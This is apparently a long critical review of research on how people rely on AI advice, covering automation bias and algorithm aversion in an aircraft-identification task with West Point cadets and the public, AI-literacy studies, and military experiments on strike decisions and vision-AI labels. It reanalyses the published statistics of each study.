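The hypothesis is also that people with the most background rely on AI appropriately, but switching rates cannot establish this. The model predicts a switching rate of about 20% for people with no background and about 19% for the highest scorers. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the first figure as relative aversion to AI and the second as balanced reliance, although the two rates are nearly the same. If their figure of 16% for the top of the index is used instead, the highest scorers would appear more averse to AI than people with no background.

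The study's best evidence for appropriate reliance comes from the appendix chart of useful and harmful switches. Among people who got fewer than three of the five practice rounds right, the share of useful switches rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

Making useful switches 70% of the time would be a large improvement. The algorithm was right or wrong at random, so people whose first answers were right half of the time, and who switched without any sense of which answers were wrong, would make useful switches 50% of the time. To reach 70%, they would have to give up wrong answers about 2.3 times as readily as right ones. By the earlier estimates, that ratio was about 1.4 for the students in the drone simulation and about 1.7 for the people in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets.

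The effect may not be so large. The preprint does not give the number of switches behind the 70%, but it must be small. A hundred people at the top of the index would have made only about 80 switches after AI advice, which gives a margin of error of at least ten percentage points. The result also applies mainly to people with low practice scores. Those scores were mostly luck, so it is hard to see why these people would benefit most.

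The chart also leaves out refusals, so it could hide a pattern in which people with a strong background switched rarely, and did so when the advice was good, but also rejected a lot of good advice. The experiment recorded enough data to check this at each level of background.

### The dispute over the Dunning–Kruger effect

Horowitz and Kahn describe their result as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect. Psychologists disagree about whether that effect is evidence about people's self-knowledge or a by-product of how researchers calculate it.

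Suppose that everyone who takes a 20-question test is equally able and expects to get 12 right. Their scores will still differ because of luck. A person who gets 7 appears to have overestimated themselves by five, and a person who gets 13 appears to have underestimated themselves by one. The lowest scorers seem to overestimate themselves the most, although everyone has the same insight into their own ability. Statisticians call this by-product regression to the mean.

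Differences in ability can also produce the pattern, even if everyone has equal insight into their own ability. If most people are unsure of their level and guess that they are somewhat above average, the weakest will be badly wrong and the strong nearly right. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) emphasizes the limits of the scale, since a person with the lowest possible score can misjudge it only by guessing too high.

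McIntosh and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They gave 151 students and graduates a long series of visual puzzles, using one set to measure skill and another to measure performance and self-assessment, to minimize regression to the mean. In the second set, participants rated their confidence after each answer. Weaker performers were appropriately less confident than stronger ones, and were no worse at using the information they had about their own answers. The usual Dunning–Kruger pattern still appeared, overwhelmingly because of the differences in scores.

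*Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* counts dozens of replications of the Dunning–Kruger effect, and cites two of Kruger and Dunning's original studies and later work by Ehrlinger and colleagues as evidence against the regression account. Not every attempt has succeeded, as the title of *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* indicates. Replications cannot rule out the regression account, because a statistical artefact would also replicate reliably. Kruger and Dunning's finding, mentioned in *Knowing About Knowing*, that training people in the skill greatly reduced the effect is harder to dismiss.

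This artefact cannot have produced the curve in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft results, because they never subtracted anyone's score from a self-estimate. But if McIntosh and colleagues are right, the Dunning–Kruger effect is no reason to expect such a curve. The criticism applies less to the beginner's bubble, because Sanchez and Dunning tracked confidence as people gained experience and did not have to sort them by score.

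### Other studies of AI literacy

Researchers have since studied how "AI literacy", roughly the ability to understand and use AI, relates to people's behaviour. Their results include linear increases, linear decreases and no relationship, but not another rise and fall.

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) did the most extensive work, reporting seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. In six of them, they tested people's knowledge of AI with 17 or 25 multiple-choice questions, a much better measure than a two-question quiz. People who knew less were generally keener to use AI. Among 234 undergraduates, those with lower scores were more willing to have a chatbot help with their assignments. In a representative sample of 1,006 Americans, those with lower scores were more willing to let an algorithm, instead of a person, plan a business or suggest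 what to do on a date.

People with lower scores considered AI less capable and feared it more, so a higher opinion of the technology does not explain this result. Tully and colleagues argue that AI seems magical to people who do not know how it works, particularly when it does something that appears to require a human quality such as humour or feeling.

Their last study tested this explanation by varying the task. For tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece, each additional correct answer on the 17-question test lowered the preference for AI by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. For tasks that do not, such as checking facts for a news outlet, each additional correct answer raised the preference by 0.08 points.

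Identifying an aircraft by its wing and tail is much closer to checking facts. If the same pattern holds here, people who know more about AI should be more willing to use an algorithm for this task. That prediction fits the rising part of Horowitz and Kahn's curve but not the falling part.

The comparison is limited because Tully and colleagues measured people's preferences and self-reported behavior, not whether they followed a particular piece of advice. They also fitted straight lines, which cannot show a rise followed by a fall. If most people in a sample are past the peak, the fitted line will slope downward.

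*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) found overconfidence where the hypothesis predicts balance. In the study, 246 people used ChatGPT to help them solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. On average, they got 13 right but thought they had got 16.5. People who rated their own technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their results more.

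The correlation was only 0.21, so technical understanding accounted for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The other two kinds of literacy measured, critical appraisal and practical use, had no significant relationship with overestimation. Because participants rated their own understanding, people who think well of themselves in general may have rated both their understanding and their performance highly. The study also measured how well people judge their own results, not how often they defer to AI.

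Self-ratings were even poorer predictors in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026). Students' ratings of their own command of generative AI predicted neither how well they regulated their use of it in a science task nor how well they performed. A workshop on AI literacy improved how they used it but hardly changed their self-ratings. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed what students had learned instead of only measuring it. It also gives some reason to doubt that a little teaching makes people rely on AI more blindly, at least when they are taught to question its answers.

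## West Point cadets on the same aircraft task

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 West Point cadets. They compared the cadets with the 702 participants in the 2022 nine-country survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

### Two opposite predictions

The researchers saw reasons why military training might make automation bias worse. Officers who prepare for fast, automated combat may get used to handing decisions to software, even when they know it makes errors. Those keenly aware of their own limits may overrate a machine that is supposed to be more accurate. And the average officer may not know enough about AI to see where it fails.

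They also had reasons to expect the opposite. Every cadet, English majors included, learns about military technology and its responsible use, and West Point teaches all of them the basics of working with AI. Its theme for the academic year 2024–25 was "The Human and the Machine: Leadership on the Emerging Battlefield". Cadets also have a motive to learn to use such systems properly, because they become second lieutenants who may have to use them in combat.

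The researchers predicted that cadets would show less algorithm aversion than the public, whether they overtrusted AI or had well-judged trust in it. Cadets who overtrust AI have no reason to refuse its advice, and those with well-judged trust should refuse it only when it is wrong.

### What the scores count

Kahn and colleagues scored only the easier rounds in which the advice came from an algorithm. In those rounds, participants could check the answer by comparing the aircraft's wing and tail with a guide.

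Sorted by whether the advice was right and whether the participant switched, the rounds came out as follows:

| | Public (1,592 rounds) | Cadets (516 rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong advice ("automation bias") | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch to right advice ("algorithm aversion") | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Switched to right advice | about 78 (5%) | about 29 (6%) |
| Did not switch to wrong advice | about 653 (41%) | about 238 (46%) |

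The last two rows are approximate. They follow from the first two if the algorithm was right in exactly half of the rounds, as the random assignment implies.

Cadets made less than half as many automation bias errors per round as the public, a statistically significant difference. Algorithm aversion was practically the same in both groups. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to take good advice. Both groups seem to have failed to use nearly all of the good advice, since they switched in only about one in ten rounds in which the algorithm was correct.

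That impression is misleading, because the aversion score seems to include people who had nothing to switch to. According to the article, the counts cover only rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 people with five easier rounds each, 45% of them with an algorithm, make about 1,580 rounds, and the same sum for the cadets gives about 519. The published totals of 1,592 and 516 therefore match *all* easier rounds with an algorithm. Contradictions alone would come to about half as many. (Contradictions from all ten rounds, easy and hard, would also give roughly the right totals, but that reading fits the study's regression less well.)

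If the totals cover all easier rounds with an algorithm, "algorithm aversion" includes cases where a participant identified the aircraft correctly, the algorithm gave the same answer, and the participant kept it. A cadet who identified every aircraft correctly and never changed an answer would score about 50%.

### How much good advice participants refused

To find the real refusals, one has to know how often first answers were right. The article does not give this for the timed rounds, but the practice scores, 52% for the public and 77% for the cadets, can stand in for it. They imply the following:

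| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Right first answers that wrong advice contradicted | about 414 | about 199 |
| Share of these given up | 35% | 10% |
| Wrong first answers that right advice contradicted | about 382 | about 59 |
| Share of these given up | 20% | 49% |

On these numbers, the public rejected about four-fifths of the advice that could have helped them, and the cadets rejected about half. The students in the drone simulation gave up roughly 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones.

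The figures in the bottom row are uncertain, especially for the cadets. By chance, the algorithm could easily have been right in 20 more or 20 fewer of their rounds than the expected 258, which alone could change the number of useful switches from 29 to anywhere between 9 and 49. The public's figures also look odd, because they imply that people gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. They would not imply this if the public's first answers in these rounds were right about 65% of the time, which is possible if people learned something from the practice rounds.

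The number of refusals is easier to estimate. In about 199 of the 229 cases that count as aversion among cadets, the cadet would already have been right. That leaves about 30 refusals of good advice, or 6% of the rounds, compared with about 304, or 19%, for the public. If time pressure cut the cadets' accuracy to 65% while the public's stayed at 52%, the cadets' share would rise to 12%, still well below the public's. It would reach the public's level only if the cadets' first answers were no more accurate than the public's.

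The cadets probably refused good advice less often than the public, at least partly because they needed it less often. It is unclear whether they were also more willing to accept good advice when they needed it. Kahn and colleagues treat the similar aversion scores as evidence against their third hypothesis, but the hypothesis remains open until someone counts the rounds with right and wrong first answers separately.

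The same problem affects the finding that aversion was far more common than bias in both groups. Among cadets, the gap shrinks from 229 for aversion and 20 for bias to roughly 30 and 20.

### Why the error rate appears as both 3.9% and 8.3%

Kahn and colleagues also compared the groups with a regression that controls for AI background, attitudes to AI, practice score, age and sex. The estimated probability of following wrong advice was 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for cadets. These figures are about twice as high as the 9.0% and 3.9% because they leave out the rounds in which the algorithm was right and nobody could make this mistake.

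The adjustment changed very little. Dividing the 143 errors by half of 1,592 rounds gives 18.0%, and dividing the cadets' 20 errors by half of 516 rounds gives 7.8%.

The 18.2% and 8.3% are not reversal rates either, because they include rounds in which the participant and the algorithm made the same mistake and the participant had no contrary advice to follow. The regression uses 870 rounds, too many for the algorithm to have contradicted the participant in all of them. A wrong algorithm contradicts only participants who answered correctly. At the practice scores, that would happen in about 610 of the easier rounds, and excluding participants with missing answers would lower that number.

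This way of counting makes the cadets look easier to mislead than they were. They were right more often, so wrong advice had more chances to contradict and mislead them. When it did contradict a right answer, the cadets abandoned that answer an estimated 10% of the time, compared with 35% for the other participants. That gap is wider than either published pair of figures suggests.

The difference between the cadets and the public rests on few errors. The cadets made 20, compared with about 46 expected at the public's rate. In the regression, their odds of following wrong advice were about 0.39 times those of the public (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.81). This group of cadets was almost certainly less easily misled, but its advantage could be modest or very large.

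### Tested advisers and untested ones

The researchers also compared how often participants switched after each kind of advice:

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| AI algorithm | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Human analyst | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| "Extensive testing and training" | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |

The percentages in the table have a different base from the switching rates elsewhere in the article, which are shares of all rounds with advice (23% for the public and 14% for cadets). The table's percentages are about half as high, and the article does not explain what they are shares of. They are useful for comparing the rows but not for comparing the cadets with participants in other experiments.

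Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been well tested, a highly significant difference. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a person had little effect on them. Young, educated members of the public responded to neither the testing nor the type of adviser. Kahn and colleagues link the cadets' behaviour to West Point's aim of "justified confidence", meaning that a user's expectations of a system should match its real accuracy.

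The cadets who gave more weight to the well-tested adviser gained nothing by it, because every adviser was right half of the time. But they did respond sensibly to the only information they had about its quality, which is probably the most that an experiment without feedback could show. They may also just have read the description more carefully, since a cadet who skipped the line about testing could not respond to it.

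### Whether education explains the gap

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the result as a training effect and says West Point's efforts "seemed to work". But Kahn and colleagues did not measure the cadets before and after a course, or compare cadets who had taken one with cadets who had not. They write that the cadets' training appears to make appropriate use of AI more likely, but that they cannot prove it and that the causal mechanism is outside the scope of the article. Horowitz told Defense One that the result "suggests" such training could be effective, and that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

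The study's figures give reason to doubt that education about AI is the main cause of the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets knew more about AI, averaging 0.53 on the knowledge quiz against the public's 0.27, but in the regression people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice. The coefficient is close to zero and, if anything, slightly positive. Being a cadet still made a large difference with AI background held constant.

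The switching rates also suggest that cadets had not learned to be careful with AI in particular. If they had, they should have differed from the public mainly after AI advice. They switched 5.6 percentage points less often than the public after AI advice and 5.0 points less often after a human analyst's advice, so almost all of the gap is a general reluctance to change an answer. Kahn and colleagues scored errors only for AI advice. Scoring the human-analyst rounds in the same way would show directly whether the cadets' resistance to bad advice has anything to do with AI.

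Skill at the task is a simpler explanation. People who can tell the aircraft apart have less reason to follow anyone's advice. The practice score has no effect in the regression, but five rounds are a poor measure of skill. Luck accounts for roughly two-thirds of the variation in the cadets' scores, not much less than in the 2022 survey. Controlling for such a noisy score removes only part of the difference in skill, and the rest appears as an effect of West Point.

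Studies in other fields have found that experience of a task gives some protection against bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions in educational tutoring, tutors who saw only the AI's label made errors in 66% of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 75.5% for participants recruited online. The two groups did not differ significantly without AI suggestions. Neither result depends on teaching people about AI, and the more experienced group still made many errors in both studies.

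Effort may matter as much as skill. The public did barely better than guessing during practice, which suggests that many people had not learned the three features or were not trying very hard. The cadets were volunteers. The course director emailed 529 of them, and the 45% who completed the survey received bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total. The incentive was weak, but cadets who give up twelve minutes at a course director's request may well be more conscientious than people filling in an online poll. The course, an introduction to international relations, did not select for an interest in technology because all cadets must take it.

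Matching on age and education also left other differences in place:

- The public sample came from nine countries, and the regression does not control for country. Some of the gap could lie between Americans and other people.
- 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the public. In the full survey of 2022, women switched more often than men. The regression controls for sex, but the raw figures do not.
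- 59% of the cadets were studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with 36% of the public.

The three years between the surveys matter most when comparing attitudes. Among the public, people who agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points. Among the cadets, those who disagreed led by 7 points. Someone who doubts that AI is more accurate than people has a good reason to keep their own answer. But the public was surveyed in 2022, before most people had seen a chatbot confidently state something false, and the cadets were surveyed in 2025. Kahn and colleagues accept that wider exposure to AI since 2022 explains some of the cadets' higher scores for AI background, but they argue that the average person's knowledge has not changed enough to invalidate the comparison. They could have avoided the time gap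 by surveying a new group of American students in the same month as the cadets.

### The cadets' place on the curve

Kahn and colleagues say that the cadets started further along the path to accurate calibration, and count this as early support for their prediction of less bias. The path is the rise and later fall in switching from the 2022 survey. The cadets' low error rate would support this claim only if the cadets were well past the peak.

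The cadets are closer to the peak of the fitted curve from 2022. They averaged 0.41 on the AI background index, and the curve peaks at about 0.42. The two numbers are not quite on the same scale, because the new index weights knowledge, familiarity and experience equally and counts a technical degree as experience. With the old weights, the cadets would average about 0.39 and the young public about 0.25.

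Those scores are where the curve predicts the heaviest reliance on AI. It predicts that the cadets would switch slightly more than the public, in roughly 25% of rounds with AI advice compared with 24%. Over all rounds with advice, the cadets actually switched in 14%, compared with the public's 23%.

The plain averages from 2022 fit the hypothesis better, because they peak at a score of around 0.2 and level off by 0.4. By those averages, the cadets are past the peak and the public is close to it. But the new regression shows no link between AI background and errors, which still counts against background as the cause. That regression fits a straight line, so it could miss a rise followed by a fall, and it models errors instead of switches.

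The cadets' scores ranged from 0 to 0.90, but they made only 20 errors in total. That is too few to show whether errors rise and fall with background inside a single institution, where age, nationality and military training vary much less than in the nine-country survey. A larger sample of cadets could show this, particularly if the researchers also tested them at the start of their studies, before West Point had taught them anything about AI.

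## Soldiers and cadets deciding on strikes that may kill civilians

The West Point cadets only had to say whose aircraft they were looking at. An officer who approves a strike must know what the target is and then decide whether to attack it when other people may die too.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) explains the principles that govern decisions on strikes that may kill civilians. The principle of distinction allows combatants to deliberately attack enemy fighters and military objects, but not civilians. The principle of proportionality requires them to weigh the civilian harm they expect from an attack on a legitimate target (collateral damage) against the value of the military objective.

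Unlike the drone and aircraft tasks, a judgement about proportionality often has no correct answer. The law forbids excessive collateral damage, but Shereshevsky points out that it leaves broad discretion over what counts as excessive. If a strike on a commander's house would probably kill four neighbours, two conscientious officers can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to strike. The law also permits, but does not require, attacks on lawful targets, so an officer who holds back has not necessarily made a mistake.

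When a decision has no right answer, researchers cannot count cases of automation bias and algorithm aversion as Kahn and colleagues did. They can still compare choices made with and without advice, after opposite advice, or after the same advice from a person and a machine. These comparisons can show that advice influenced choices, but not that the influence did harm.

A strike recommendation also combines a factual claim (a commander is in this house, with about four civilians nearby) with a proposal to attack. Someone may reject the proposal because they doubt the claim, or they may believe the claim and still refuse. The experiments with soldiers and cadets differ widely in how much information participants had to accept without being able to check it.

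### Israeli personnel and a replica of a targeting system

Shereshevsky, a legal scholar, ran the largest of these studies with political scientist Michael Gross and cybersecurity researcher Ryan Shandler. They published it as *Black Box Warfare* in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. In two experiments, 2,015 participants read scenarios and decided whether to approve the strikes described. The information came from either the replica system or human intelligence officers, the traditional source of targets.

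Participants approved strikes less readily when the information came from the system, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. This difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. Shereshevsky adds that the team found no evidence of automation bias, and warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The finding contradicts the common prediction that soldiers will simply trust a machine more than a person. It does not show how often they would approve a strike that the system had got wrong. Suppose, to take invented figures, that soldiers approve 80% of strikes based on an officer's information and 70% of those based on the system's, and that one in ten of the system's targets is a mistake. Soldiers who approve 70% overall could be doing either of these things:

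| | Sound targets approved | Mistaken targets approved | All targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers who cannot spot mistakes | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Soldiers who spot most mistakes | 76% | 16% | 70% |

Both groups are ten points more averse to the system than to the officers. But the soldiers in the top row approve most of the system's mistakes, which is the rubber-stamping that people worry about. To tell the two groups apart, researchers would have to include mistaken targets that a careful reader could catch and count how many the soldiers approved.

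Approving fewer of the machine's strikes would be reasonable if the soldiers had grounds to think it less accurate than the officers, so lower approval does not show that they judged it unfairly.

The effect of collateral damage has a possible explanation that doesn't involve any special dislike of machines in moral matters. Let *q* be the chance that the source is right about the target, *V* the value of destroying the target if it is, and *C* the weight of the expected civilian harm, which happens either way. If one can put *V* and *C* on the same scale, the strike is worth approving only when *qV* is greater than *C*, which means that

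*q* > *C*/*V*.

Suppose soldiers believe that officers are right 90% of the time and the system 80% of the time. If they weigh the civilian harm at 30% of the target's value, both sources are reliable enough to justify a strike. If they weigh it at 85%, only the officers are. A modest, constant doubt about the system's accuracy would then affect approvals only when many civilians were at risk. The researchers' finding fits this explanation, but it also fits a feeling that a machine should have no part in such decisions.

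The effect of added detail fits the first explanation somewhat better. If soldiers can inspect the evidence themselves, they have less need to guess how reliable its source is. According to a reader's summary in the comments under Schneier's post, the scenarios in the second experiment included three points of source data. The abstract calls such features "explainable AI", meaning the system gives some of the reasons for its output.

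It is less clear whether the detail closed the gap completely. Shereshevsky writes that it "eliminated" the gap, while according to the abstract, explainable features reduce aversion. Both can be true if a small difference remained but was no longer statistically significant. The reader's summary also suggests that only the second experiment included the source data. If so, the estimate of the detail's effect comes from comparing two experiments whose participants may have differed in other ways.

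The gap would close if soldiers approved more of the system's strikes, or if they examined the officers' information more closely and approved fewer of the officers' strikes. The abstract presents the change as an improvement because the features encouraged "more thoughtful evaluations" of recommendations. But approving more strikes is not in itself an improvement, and in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, written explanations did not help people catch wrong advice. The test would again be whether soldiers given more detail approved fewer mistaken strikes.

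The same reader reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, and that more technologically literate people were more certain of their decisions. The differences in approval may matter as much in practice as the difference between sources, though they concern general willingness to strike rather than trust in AI.

Another reader wondered whether soldiers behave differently when they know researchers are watching. If participants who saw the AI system guessed that the study was about blind trust in machines, they may have scrutinised the system more than they would have on duty. Participants who saw an officer's information had no such cue, so this would have widened the gap between the two groups.

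### Belgian cadets with an aggressive or a cautious AI

Unlike the Israeli study, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) included a condition in which participants decided without a recommendation. Cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack based on the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. They completed one block of trials without AI, one with an "aggressive" AI and one with a "conservative" AI. Some trials were morally difficult, and two other types were not.

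In the morally difficult trials, the AI's input influenced the cadets' choices. Using two AIs with opposite leanings was a good way to test this, because if a single AI had recommended attacking in some trials and holding back in others, its effects could have cancelled out in the overall attack rate.

Like the drone simulation, the experiment had no human adviser, so it cannot show whether a person with the same two leanings would have influenced the cadets as much.

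The researchers also measured the cadets' sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their results. Psychologists can ask people about this directly or measure it implicitly, usually by how short the interval between an action and its result seems to them. The implicit measure rose in the morally difficult trials. When asked directly, cadets felt less responsible with an AI than without one, whether it encouraged or discouraged a strike.

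Many ethicists would find this worrying. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes the fear of "moral buffering", in which people follow a machine partly because sharing the decision with it protects them from guilt. But a lower rating may also be honest, since someone who took advice into account did not make the decision entirely alone.

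### The same task under time pressure

The Belgian group then tested whether people rely on the AI more when they are rushed. It had reason to expect this because, in an earlier experiment by Tatasciore and Loft, people who assigned unmanned vehicles to missions were worse at detecting an automated adviser's errors when they had 12 seconds instead of 25.

*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels each judged 180 scenarios. They had either 15 or 4 seconds for each scenario, with or without an AI recommendation. A third of the scenarios clearly called for an attack, because enemies were present and no civilians or infrastructure were at risk. Another third clearly called for restraint. In the rest, an attack would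 eliminate enemies but probably harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could endanger allied troops.

Participants attacked in 95.8% of the clear attack scenarios, 1.8% of the clear restraint scenarios and 60.3% of the morally difficult ones. They evidently understood the task, and only the difficult scenarios left much room for advice to change their decisions.

The researchers report no effect of the AI or the time limit on the attack rate, but their analysis cannot show whether people ignored the AI. The article does not say which way the AI advised in the difficult scenarios. If it recommended attacks in half of them, participants could have attacked 75% of the time when it recommended attacking and 45% when it advised against it, and the average would still be 60%. The researchers also did not record a first answer before the advice, so they could not count reversals. Comparing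 attack rates after each recommendation would show whether the advice influenced participants, if the researchers kept a record of what the AI advised.

The sample is also small. Judging by the degrees of freedom, the analysis of attacks includes only 28 of the 36 participants, and the analysis of responsibility includes 34. The article does not explain the difference. Some participants may have incomplete data because they missed deadlines.

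Participants felt less responsible with the AI. On a scale from −100 ("not at all responsible") to 100 ("fully responsible"), they averaged 75.2 without it and 69.1 with it. The shorter time limit had a smaller effect, lowering the average from 73.3 to 70.8. Both differences are statistically significant, but the drop with the AI is only 3% of the scale's range, and participants still felt largely responsible.

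Salatino and colleagues suggest that time pressure may lead to overreliance on the AI, partly because time pressure lowered feelings of responsibility. Their data don't establish this link, because a person rushed to decide in four seconds can feel less responsible for lack of time to think, even without relying on the AI.

### American cadets with a robot or a human adviser

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) compared a robot adviser with a human one. During a course in military strategy, 62 US cadets had three months to get to know their adviser while working in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a human for the other 21, and gave both groups the same help with gathering intelligence, validating targets and analysing threats.

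The cadets then faced a dilemma about an imaginary war. It was far removed from any single strike. They had to choose how to divide the deaths between soldiers and civilians:

| Option | Who dies | Approximate total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All soldiers, no civilians | 6 million |
| 2 | Most soldiers, few civilians | 6 million |
| 3 | A balance of both | 5 million |
| 4 | Most civilians, few soldiers | 5 million |
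| 5 | All civilians, no soldiers | 4 million |

Each cadet answered three times. After the first answer, the adviser recommended in writing that the cadet minimise total deaths, which pointed to option 5. The researchers call this advice utilitarian because it judges actions by their overall consequences. After the second answer, the same adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths, which pointed to option 1. The researchers call this advice deontological, meaning based on duties and rights, such as a civilian's right not to be a target.

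| | Human adviser | Robot adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after the first advice | 10 of 21 (48%) | 20 of 41 (49%) |
| Of those, changed it again after the opposite advice | 10 of 10 | 18 of 20 |
| Median answer before advice | 2 | 2 |
| Median answer after the first advice | 3 | 3 |
| Median answer after the opposite advice | 1 | 2 |

Nearly all of the changes were towards the advice. Tossell and colleagues conclude that robots can influence moral judgements as effectively as people do.

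The evidence that the two advisers were equally persuasive is weak because there were so few cadets. The robot's lead of about one percentage point has a margin of error of roughly 26 points, so one adviser could have been much more persuasive than the other. The researchers say they tested whether the difference was small enough to ignore, which they defined as less than 0.75 points on the five-point scale, but they do not report the result. That limit is also high, given that the median cadet moved by only one point.

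The experiment also had no group that answered three times without advice. Asking people the same question again, right after a message about it, encourages them to reconsider. Some of the 30 cadets might have changed their answers after any reminder that total deaths mattered, even one in the instructions.

Tossell and colleagues interpret the final answers as a sign that the cadets partly absorbed the advice. Of the 30 cadets who changed their answer after the first recommendation, 16 finished with their original answer and 14 with a different one. The researchers describe the 14 as having integrated the new guidance and made a lasting change.

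The published counts suggest instead that the advice to minimise total deaths had a lasting effect on one cadet at most. After the second recommendation, 34 cadets changed their answer, all of them towards sparing civilians. Of these, 28 had also changed their answer after the first recommendation, and the other six had not. Across the whole group, 19 cadets ended more protective of civilians than they had started, and one ended less protective. Those 20 must be the six plus the 14, so 13 of the 14 ended further from the first recommendation than they had started.

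The last recommendation may have had more influence because it came last or because it suited the cadets better. Most had leaned towards protecting civilians from the start, and the researchers always gave the utilitarian advice first. Giving half of the cadets the advice in the opposite order would have distinguished between these explanations.

Cadets advised by a robot and cadets advised by a human differed more in their written reasons than in their choices. One cadet with a robot adviser wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Others valued the robot for intelligence but not for moral advice. One cadet called the human adviser an idiot, but none of the cadets he advised doubted that he was capable of moral reasoning. Few in either group said they had simply done as they were told. Some cadets who changed their choice after the robot's advice cited the number of lives saved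 and did not mention the robot.

These explanations are weak evidence of what influenced the cadets, because people often cannot tell what influenced them, and a cadet may not like to admit having followed a machine. The experiment also had no group that had just met its adviser, so it cannot show whether the three months of teamwork made the robot more persuasive.

### Australian cadets and labels on a gunsight

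The Australian experiments tested a different kind of aid, "vision AI", which is software that detects, tracks and labels objects in a video, for example as a person, a vehicle or a weapon. It does not tell the operator what to do. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, some systems also recognise protected symbols such as the red cross, or gestures such as raised hands.

Researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra ran an exploratory pilot study in 2023 with cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy. *Gunning for an edge* (McLaughlin, 2023) reports that a commercial system called Athena AI identified people, vehicles and the objects people carried as they approached a checkpoint. The team's poster, *The Ethics of Vision AI on the Battlefield* (Molloy, Huybers and colleagues, 2023), notes that painting weapons in unusual colours can make the software fail.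 The team recommended a more controlled experiment.

In a 2024 experiment, 81 trainee officers played the gunner of a remotely operated weapon. From a shelter 500 metres away, they protected colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Both enemy fighters and armed civilians were in the area, so someone carrying a weapon was not necessarily an enemy. The gunners' orders were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

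Each participant watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and either clicked the mouse to shoot or let the clip run out. In one series, a person in military or civilian clothes emerged from a cabin and produced a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or a woman walked past and produced a gun or a phone. The researchers counted shooting as correct only if the person had a weapon. They added correct labels to some clips, wrong labels to others and none to the rest. The labels imitated what Athena AI might display, but no AI was running.

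This task is closer to threat identification than to a proportionality judgement, because a civilian could die only if the gunner misjudged the person in the sights. No bystanders were in the line of fire, and nobody had to weigh a military gain against civilian deaths.

The first 54 participants saw clear footage, and the labels had no significant effect. The researchers suspected that people had no need of labels when they could see the objects perfectly well, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 participants. The labels still had no significant effect. The shares of correct decisions were:

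| | Clear footage | Blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| No label | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Wrong label | 75.9% | 72.2% |

(The paper attributes these figures to the clips with the rifle and camera alone. But they average 77.6% and 69.4%, the accuracy it gives for all clips together, so they almost certainly cover both series.)

With blurred footage, participants did slightly better with wrong labels than with correct ones, surely by chance. The samples are too small to rule out a moderate effect. Even if one treats every decision as independent, the difference between correct and wrong labels has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points for the clear footage and 12 for the blurred footage.

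### Why the gunners were not reluctant to shoot

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report that participants seemed to hesitate before firing. When the footage was clear, participants were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have fired.

These two percentages cannot mean that. Half of the clips showed a weapon, so the overall accuracy would be the average of the two, 82.5%, and not the reported 77.6%. The caption of the chart points to another reading, because it says that the chart sorts the results by what participants decided. On that reading, 96.1% of the decisions to hold fire were correct, and 68.9% of the decisions to shoot. Working backwards from the overall accuracy gives these figures:

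| | Clear footage | Blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Shot a person with a weapon | about 94% | about 90% |
| Shot a person without a weapon | about 38% | about 51% |

Participants erred towards shooting. The paper's statistical model implies that, averaged over clothing and labels, they shot the person with the camera about 71% of the time in the clear footage and 86% in the blurred footage. The researchers attribute this to the camera's unusual shape, which they chose because soldiers encounter unfamiliar objects. Participants shot the person with the phone much less often.

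The lack of an effect is more troubling than it first appears, because a correct label on the camera could have prevented a wrongful shooting, which was by far the most common mistake. A label on the rifle could help participants little, since they almost always recognised it.

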